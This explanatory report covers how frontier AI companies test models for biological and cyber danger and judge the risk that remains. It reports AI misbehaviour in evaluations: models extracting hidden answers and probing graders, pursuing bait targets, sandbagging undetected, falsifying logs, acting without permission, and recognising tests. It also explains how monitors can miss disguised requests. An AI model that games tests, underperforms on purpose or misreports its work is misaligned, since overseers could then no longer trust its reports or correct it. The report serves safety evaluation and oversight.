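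The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers, and it makes a threefold improvement at a typical task unlikely. It doesn't exclude a doubling, which could still matter if many people made the attempt. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the trial didn't measure how much a model would help with those steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

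These same models had outperformed experts on some written biology tests. Part of the explanation may be that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice doesn't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. However, the heaviest users did no better than the others at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what novices need to learn is easier to show than to describe.

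For the next trial, Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, more training in using the models, and recording progress at every step so that a low final success rate doesn't hide the effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the research and had a representative on the study's advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### Quick tests and deep dives

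OpenAI can't wait for an eight-week trial before every release, so its Preparedness Framework uses two kinds of evaluation. Scalable evaluations are automated tests, each with an indicative threshold set in advance, that OpenAI runs on every model the framework covers. Deep dives are slower investigations that check their results.

Quick tests, such as written questions, are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing it. Suppose a model can help a novice grow a pathogen only if it can diagnose failed experiments. If it can't answer written questions about failed experiments, it probably can't help the novice. If it answers them well, the novice may still fail at other steps.

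A high score on a quick test is a reason to investigate further. OpenAI set its indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 biologists with PhDs. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused. With only 12 people, the threshold depends on the top two or three scores, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

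OpenAI has even less evidence for setting thresholds for Critical capability in biology. It used four prediction tests based on experimental data, most of it unpublished. In one, Astra had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses could enter cells that carry a receptor from various mammals. The viruses in the experiment couldn't reproduce. Astra's best score was 0.45, against an indicative threshold of 0.75, and it also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI called setting most of these thresholds "difficult" and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

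These results count against Astra being able to design new biological threats, but the Critical threshold also covers a model that could use laboratory equipment to make a threat by itself, which none of the four tests measures. OpenAI says it is working to cover more risk pathways.

Ruling out a danger this way also depends on the test being easier than the real task, and people often misjudge what is easy for an AI model. Irregular sorted its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 39% of the hard ones but only 30% of the medium ones. A model can also fail at a part of the test unrelated to the skill being measured. In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial controls.

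A score of zero can mislead for similar reasons. One of OpenAI's older biology tests, now retired, gave the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, although choosing one at random would be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the model how many to choose, so the score may partly reflect how it approached the question. Some earlier versions of the model inferred the number from an identifier in the test's software that included "single_true".

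### Why elicitation gives only a lower bound

OpenAI tries to draw out as much of a model's ability as the attacker in the threat model could. It tests a version that almost never refuses the test questions, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools and supporting software. If the company plans to release the model's weights, testers should also train the model further, because an attacker could do the same.

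The number of tokens (pieces of text) a model may use can change its test results a great deal. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard cyber tests so that it can compare models over time, but says this limit understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, but if the attack fails, other testers or better tools might still get it to work. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous six months later because somebody has written better software for running it.

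It helps to plot the score against effort, as AISI does, because a score that levels off long before the limit is more reassuring than one that is still rising. The team can also set its indicative threshold some way below the level it fears, to allow for better tools, and repeat the tests when those tools appear. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

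This may overestimate the danger from novices, who get far less out of a model than OpenAI's engineers do. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this concern. But a skilled person could package the best prompts and tools in an app that novices can use, so the team has to estimate how likely that is in its threat model. If it seems likely, the team should test novices with such an app as well as with an ordinary chatbot.

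### Tests that models outgrow or remember

A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them, which can happen within months. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports OpenAI's figures for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The success rate rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had retired its own set of these exercises as saturated. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard suite on every attempt, even with a token limit.

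A saturated test still shows that a model can do what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. Someone has to start building a harder test before the old one becomes useless. Changing tests also makes it easier for a company to drop one with inconvenient results. Running both the old and new tests on at least one model reduces that risk. OpenAI did this with the two biology tests it retired at Astra's launch, reporting Astra's scores on both and explaining what was wrong with them.

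Models can also score well because the test material was in their training data, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it had memorized, a different published flaw in the same software.

OpenAI responded by building a version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results gave OpenAI more reason to believe the improvement was real. OpenAI uses unpublished experimental data in biology for the same purpose.

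How much contamination matters depends on the threat model. A gang attacking a power company whose computers are unpatched doesn't care whether the model remembers an old exploit or invents one. But the Critical threshold concerns unpublished flaws, which a model can't exploit from memory.

### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the test itself. METR has had particular trouble with this because it measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR uses this measure to assess two threat models, automated AI research and autonomous replication, which it calls "rogue replication". For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and judged the added risk low.

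When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden checks. The estimated time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

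- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. Discarding those attempts removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

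How to score a faked result depends partly on the threat model. A company that wants to know whether AI can replace its researchers should count it as a failure, because a researcher who fakes results isn't doing the job. An analyst who is worried about hacking should count the same behaviour as evidence of skill, because the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it had to rely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement because some of it came from the company under assessment and a trend can't reveal a sudden jump. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

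Testers can fix the weaknesses that models exploit, read the records of how a model reached its answers, and publish the score under each way of counting, as METR did. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers should state the rules clearly.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test for cheating. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra seems much less prone to cheating, provided it didn't recognise the targets as bait.

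### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* recounts a 2025 study of this by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the model's awareness themselves.

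Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that knows it is being tested still needs the ability to pass a capability test, but it may behave well in a propensity test only because it knows. That concern applies to Astra's zero on the tempting targets. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the result together with the findings on test awareness.

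METR had made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra's release. It found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra may have learned to do this, or it may simply be better behaved, and a test that it can recognise won't show which.

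*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compares records of current safety evaluations with records of real use. It measures how reliably each model can tell the two apart and how easily models can recognise each evaluation. A team could use the results for each evaluation to choose better tests, and to make those that models recognise too easily more realistic, for example by basing them on real work.

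A single figure for evaluation awareness can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which describes eight experiments on 37 open models, distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from whether that recognition changes its behaviour. A model might correctly identify a test when asked without behaving any differently because of it. The paper therefore argues that a company basing a safety claim on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness it measured.

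Testers can also check the model's written reasoning for awareness that it is being tested. OpenAI tracks how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and separately how often it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. This method misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

### Deliberate underperformance

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, affects tests of capability. A model that hides its skill at writing exploits would get weaker safeguards than it needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitors could therefore miss sandbagging, though these results aren't evidence that Astra underperforms when nobody tells it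 to. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Better elicitation is one remedy. Testers can train a version of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises more than a small amount of training should produce. They can also compare the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If a model can repair complicated flaws in ordinary software but can't exploit simple ones, testers should investigate the reason.

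If neither method settles the matter, the analyst could set the cautious upper limit that OpenAI's framework allows, based on the harmless task or on the best score from any version of the model. On one protein test, an Astra variant that doesn't refuse scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score. Both were well below the indicative threshold of 0.60. When the two scores fall on either side of a threshold, the company may have to build safeguards for an ability the model doesn't have if it uses the higher one.

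## Judging the evidence and the remaining risk

A team that reports the higher of two scores would rather build unnecessary safeguards than release a dangerous model without them. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership face the same choice when they weigh all the evidence. They must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough.

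### From a low score to "below the threshold"

Until 2025, OpenAI could mostly rely on a short argument: the model failed the tests, so it is below the threshold. In Version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The argument has four premises:

1. The model scored below the indicative threshold.
2. Any model with the dangerous ability would have scored above it.
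3. The testers got the model to do its best.
4. Nobody will get much more out of the model after release.

All four premises are easy to defend for a weak model. Suppose the indicative threshold is 60% and the model scores 15%. If clumsy prompting lowered its score by ten points, and better tools later add another ten, it would still reach only 35%. Under the same conditions, a model that scores 55% would reach 75%. The third and fourth premises therefore determine whether the stronger model stays below the threshold, but they hardly matter for the weak one.

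The second premise becomes doubtful in a less obvious way. As models improve, they start to pass the easy tests, so the team writes harder ones. The new model fails those, so the first premise is true again and the argument seems to work. But failing a hard test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe than failing an easy one. For instance, a model that can't predict how well a new bat virus enters cells might still help an expert in some other way.

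The fourth premise was already in dispute when OpenAI published its beta framework. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that no small team, however skilled, can discover everything that internet users will find after release. It concluded that companies should set thresholds assuming that other people will achieve more than the testers did.

The same test result can therefore justify different conclusions about two models. For example, a test might give a high score to 90% of dangerous models and, wrongly, to 10% of harmless ones. If the team thinks an old model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before testing, a low score reduces that to about 0.2%. If the team starts at 20% for a much more capable model, the same low score leaves a 2.7% chance. If poor elicitation or sandbagging means that the test detects only 60% of dangerous models, a low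 score still leaves a 10% chance that the more capable model is dangerous.

### When a company can't rule a danger out

Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose adding safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model needs them, and missing a danger means a loss of 50. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, going ahead without safeguards has an expected loss of 50*p*. Safeguards are the better choice when 50*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 2%. At 2.7%, the company should add safeguards, even though the model did badly on the test and is very probably harmless. This is the reasoning behind a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold.

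The 2% figure assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only 80% of the harm, the company should act above 2.5%. The figure rises much more if the precaution itself causes a large loss. A halt in development that meant a loss of 10 units would be worth it only above 20%, so the same evidence could justify a filter but not a halt, unless the danger at the higher threshold is also much worse.

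Nobody knows the true ratio, and a company that pays for the safeguards but not for most of the harm has a reason to underestimate it. With a ratio of 5 instead of 50, the company would wait to add safeguards until the probability reached 20%. Writing the ratio down is still useful, because two colleagues who disagree about a rating may agree about the model and disagree about how bad it would be to be wrong.

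One objection is that the rule restricts many harmless models, and the restrictions can disrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. If the user was repairing a hospital's software, the interruption also leaves the hospital exposed for longer. Sam Altman made a related argument in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, that companies need to deploy current models quickly to make software more secure because more powerful models are coming.

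The calculation should include these costs. If lost defensive work doubles the cost of the safeguards, the company's threshold for acting rises from 2% to 4%, but the rule still holds. The company can reduce the cost by giving vetted defenders wider access, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme.

Karnofsky raises a broader version of the worry in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024). He grants that pushing companies too early to follow standards, even voluntary ones, could produce bad rules and hold back progress, but he also warns that going too slowly could leave serious risks in place. He suggests treating early commitments like the first version of a software product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Critics would then do better to ask how often the company revises its framework than to complain that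 the first version lacks rigour. By that standard, a precautionary rating is reasonable if the company revisits it when better evidence arrives.

Another objection is alarm fatigue. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. If every launch carries the same warning, outsiders may stop reading it and staff may come to see it as paperwork. This matters less than it seems, because the main purpose of a High rating is to make the company install safeguards, which it can do even if outsiders ignore the warning.

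Fatigue is more dangerous among the people who review the alarms. Suppose one task in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million tasks, it would raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms will probably dismiss the next alarm too. OpenAI tries to avoid this by monitoring in stages. Detectors that need little compute pass suspicious activity to automated systems that investigate it more thoroughly. If the later stages removed 99% of the false alarms and kept the real ones, the reviewer would see about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, and would have good reason to take each seriously.

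### Ratings that companies have given

OpenAI's precautionary ratings began with biology. By its own later account, OpenAI described in June 2025 how it was strengthening safeguards and working with outside experts as its models approached the High threshold. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. The company treated the model as High and applied the safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

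Cybersecurity followed a similar course. In January 2026 Altman announced that coming updates to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, would reach High for the first time. When the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it treated the model as High but described this as a precaution. Altman's announcement sounded like a prediction about the model's capabilities, while the rating at release was only a decision about which safeguards to apply, a difference readers can easily miss when they see "High" in a headline.

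On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. By 1 September, it had working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it said that Astra met the threshold.

The second statement is better supported than any of the others because it relies on a successful attack, so the evidence doesn't depend on whether the testers tried hard enough or the test was easy enough. The threshold's wording is still open to interpretation. The new rating probably changed little inside OpenAI, which had tightened its controls on 7 August. It affected the release more, since most customers did not get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

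Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September, at its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not at CB-2. Treating the model as CB-1 is the cautious choice, and if Anthropic is wrong, the harm is mostly inconvenience to some biologists. But to place the model below CB-2, Anthropic has to defend the claim that it lacks CB-2 capabilities, and all four premises have to hold for one of the most capable models in the world. It would be more useful to know how far below the line the model fell, how much effort went into eliciting its abilities, and whether a model that could replace world-leading specialists would have passed the tests than to know how many tests this one failed.

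### Astra and the promised halt

Under Version 2, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company's announcements from the summer of 2026 show what it did.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
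| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements; extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training and tests met the requirements, that many workloads were still paused, and that its largest planned run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
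| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Whether it broke its promise depends partly on when the promise took effect. If the duty to halt began with the formal rating, the company had already set its requirements and had nothing left to halt. But OpenAI also wrote in Version 2 that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, and by 7 August it had stronger evidence than a forecast. On that reading, OpenAI needs to justify the work that continued through August.

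OpenAI had a fairly good reason to halt only part of the work. Engineers need a running model to test its safeguards, so a complete halt would have stopped some of the work that was meant to end the halt. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. The partial halt was more than symbolic, since OpenAI also said that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

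The word "specified" is the harder problem, because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard beforehand. It therefore set one, applied it and judged the result within a few weeks, while a finished model was on hold. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the halt clause more closely than its wording, but outsiders can't be sure even of that, because there is no earlier published standard to compare the requirements with.

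### Estimating what gets through

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if the remaining risk is small enough. In its beta framework, OpenAI estimated this risk by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. Version 2 of the framework calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses to answer the test questions scores close to zero, but that score doesn't measure how much the model would help someone who knows how to get around the refusals.

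OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. For misuse, it considers three claims, which can be combined: that people can't get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people who have access won't misuse it.

Suppose refusals stop 95% of dangerous attempts, and monitoring stops 80% of the remaining 5%. Then 1% of all attempts get through. This assumes that monitoring works as well on attempts that got past the refusals as on any others. It may not, because the same trick can defeat both. Someone who gets past the refusals by disguising a dangerous request as a series of harmless ones may get past the monitor for the same reason. If monitoring fails entirely on half of the attempts that get past the refusals, that 2.5% gets through, along with a fifth of the other 2.5%. The total is 3%, three times the first estimate,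 even though each safeguard's results when tested separately are unchanged.

A team can look for this by testing the monitor on attempts that have already got past the model's refusals, rather than on a general sample. It can also build layers that fail for different reasons, such as a check on who the customer is, which doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

The 95% is itself hard to establish. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement for a single layer. But real attackers don't choose their methods at random, and once somebody finds an approach that works, others will copy it. Some other measures in OpenAI's framework come closer to what a determined attacker would experience, such as how many resources testers need to succeed, how many accounts they can open without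 detection, and how long the company takes to close a newly discovered gap.

The remaining risk also depends on where the safeguards are running. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but the agents were in an evaluation that didn't use those safeguards. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous actions where it runs, but covers only 90% of the company's work. Almost 11% of dangerous actions then get through, nearly all of them in the uncovered work. Improving the safeguard to 99.9% reduces this to about 10%, while extending it to all the work reduces it to 1%.

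A risk estimate made for one stage of development can't simply be carried over to the next, because even a good training sandbox offers little protection once the model is working on a customer's computer. OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, the company depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the system around it.

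The analyst uses the threat model to estimate how much harm the attempts could cause. With 1,000 serious attempts a year, a 1% leak means ten people get dangerous help. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. At a 3% leak, it is 150. The safeguards team can measure the leak fairly well, but the one-in-1,000 chance is mostly a judgement, and an error in it could easily matter more than the difference between 1% and 3%. Leadership can't get an acceptable number of expected deaths from this calculation or from OpenAI's framework.

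### If a rival's model is already available

The 50 deaths fairly measure what the release adds only if the attackers would otherwise have had nothing comparable. For the same reason, OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows the company to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and 90 of them would use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI's safeguards then stop or slow only the other ten, while still inconveniencing every honest customer.

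The argument holds only while the rival's model remains available. If the rival fixes its safeguards a month later, the 90 will look for another model and can turn to OpenAI's, whose safeguards are still relaxed. The clause sets no date for restoring the original safeguards. A release of model weights does raise the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall the copies.

The clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and to share information supporting that claim, which limits a race to the bottom. If two companies followed this rule, neither could become less protective than the other.

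If five companies each raised the overall risk by 5%, together they would raise it by 28%, though each could say that its own contribution wasn't meaningful. OpenAI's 2021 baseline was meant to solve this problem for capabilities, but the baseline for safeguards changes with what other companies do.

### Promises to pause

Competition also affects whether companies keep their promises to halt development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies' policies it compared set conditions for halting both if safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic had made one of the clearest of these commitments, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions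 to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may achieve little. Its rivals continue, a less careful company soon has the most capable model, and the company that stopped has less money and influence to improve matters. The case against it is that companies seldom have a significant lead. In a close race, every developer could give the same reason for continuing, and none would ever have to pause. A conditional pledge also gives rivals less reason to think that the company would match their restraint.

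Both companies slowed down that autumn. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. So Anthropic's weaker pledge didn't prevent a delay. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and outsiders can't predict when it will begin the next one.

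The pause that came closest to a finished product had little to do with capability thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. These are problems of propensity, which a model could have while being no better at hacking than the one before, so a promise to pause at a capability threshold would not have applied. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons both favored withholding it, which made the decision easier than most.

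### What a safety case adds

A safety case is meant to cover both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a specific context, so an argument about a model in a sealed test environment doesn't cover the same model with internet access.

Safety cases also shift the burden of proof. A company that relies on thresholds can go ahead unless somebody shows that the model has crossed one, whereas a company that relies on safety cases has to wait until somebody shows that going ahead is safe enough. If a test is missing, the company can still proceed under a threshold, but its safety case lacks evidence it needs.

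A company might argue that a particular training run won't cause serious harm outside the company because training doesn't reward the model for breaking rules, the model can't reach outside systems, and people would notice and stop it if it tried. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence. The capability rating shows how strong the containment has to be, but it doesn't establish any of the three.

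In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for cases of this kind, which developers would write before frontier reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, measure whether models recognise tests, and stop a run if results pass set limits. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what monitors need to read. Developers should also keep records that the agents can't alter. Such records would have helped investigators after some agents falsified their logs in July.

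According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the proposal would also have several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. That is more power than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This is sensible, because otherwise the research team gets the credit for a fast run but leaves the safety team to take the blame for a bad one. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

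OpenAI also wants the documents to record dissent, using exercises in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. This may be the most valuable part for a risk analyst, because before approving the run, a manager would have to answer objections that used to stay in private messages.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, and on a literal reading they would not cover an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later required a safety review at each stage, which may close this gap, depending on what the review contains.

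Mowshowitz thinks the full list would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He still worries about the reliance on listing dangers one by one. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He is right, at least for estimating risk, because a hundred failed escape attempts are evidence about a model's propensity to try, and a log of only successful escapes would omit them.

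OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. There is also no agreed threshold for passing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open what risk is unacceptable. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic said a good one should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but declined to name a target because too much depended on information it did not yet have. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

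Safety cases take time to write, and other people need time to challenge them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that it moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors, and that he blames culture more than missing rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, a company could adopt safety cases and still rush to complete them just before a run.

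Outside reviewers can make that harder. OpenAI says the work of its embedded assessors will complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If an assessor finds one of these claims false, that identifies a specific fault in the company's argument. Some of the evidence will come from conversations with staff, though, and Apollo can't publish anything based on those unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

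## The backgrounds of risk analysts

To write an argument that can withstand criticism from outside assessors, a risk analyst needs to know some biology, some computer security, how AI models behave and how attackers think. Few people have learned all of that, so companies recruit from several professions and differ over which profession matters most.

Evidence about risk analysts' backgrounds comes from job advertisements and the few analysts whose careers are public. Advertisements describe the people employers hope to find, who may differ from those they hire. In *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (2025), an advertisement for a post dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic listed three kinds of background it wanted but told readers not to rule themselves out if they had none of them. Public careers show whom companies hired,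 but the best-known ones belong to heads of teams, who may write few threat models themselves.

### What OpenAI asks of a threat modeler

OpenAI wants its threat modeler to have deep experience in threat modeling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, for example from work in security, national security or safety. Adversarial thinking means planning as an attacker would, such as by working out which dangerous questions could get past a filter meant to block them.

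The threat modeler should also know AI alignment research. Someone who has spent ten years studying terrorists may never have read it, but would need it to write about an AI system that causes harm nobody intended.

OpenAI also asks for the ability to connect test results to safeguards. Suppose a test shows that a model can diagnose a failed cell culture from a photograph. A biologist might report that the model is good at troubleshooting, and an engineer might report that the filter on dangerous questions works well. The threat modeler has to ask whether the filter checks photographs.

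The other requirements are to communicate clearly with technical and non-technical colleagues and to make a habit of anticipating second-order and cascading risks. For instance, if a model helps gangs shut down hospital computers, a disease outbreak in the same region may spread further before anyone notices it.

OpenAI doesn't name a degree, a minimum number of years of experience or a programming language for its threat modeler. Its other Preparedness posts are more conventional. The mitigations researcher should have a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field, at least four years of research engineering experience and at least two in AI safety. The data scientist needs to be fluent in SQL and Python or an equivalent, and OpenAI strongly prefers experience with cybersecurity data. The looser wording for the threat modeler probably reflects how new the job is, since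 hardly anyone could have trained for it. It also gives interviewers a lot of discretion, because "deep experience" of adversarial thinking could describe a retired detective or a young security engineer.

OpenAI pays the threat modeler $325,000 plus equity, which is similar to what it pays technical specialists, though towards the lower end. The researcher gets $295,000 to $445,000 and the data scientist $347,000 to $400,000. An earlier version of the advertisement called the post Threat Modeling Lead and had the same requirements.

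### Comparable jobs elsewhere

The closest equivalent to OpenAI's threat modeler at another company is the role advertised in Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*. FSF stands for the company's Frontier Safety Framework. This person models severe risks before and after safeguards, helps define the framework's thresholds, and writes the company's external safety reports. The person also manages a team of researchers, while OpenAI's advertisement doesn't mention managing staff.

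The UK government's AI Security Institute recruits for similar work. Its *Expression of Interest* invites applications to the chemical and biological risks team, whose work includes threat modelling.

| Skill or condition | OpenAI: threat modeler | Anthropic: biosecurity scientist | Google DeepMind: risk modeling lead | AI Security Institute: chemical and biological team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | None named | Master's or PhD in a biological science, or significant professional experience in biology | PhD in economics, philosophy or a STEM subject, or equivalent experience | None named |
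| Threat modeling | Deep experience of this, risk analysis or adversarial thinking | A sample project | One way to meet the research requirement | Part of the team's work |
| Knowledge of AI | Alignment literature and how evaluations work | Prompting and working with language models | Three years of research on frontier AI safety or governance | One of several accepted backgrounds |
| Programming | Not mentioned | Clean, well-documented Python | Not mentioned | One of several accepted backgrounds |
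| Forecasting | Part of the job | Not mentioned | Experience with uncertain forecasting or research problems preferred | Not mentioned |
| Security clearance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Pay | $325,000 plus equity | $280,000–340,000 | $207,000–300,000, plus a 20% target bonus and equity | £65,000–145,000 |

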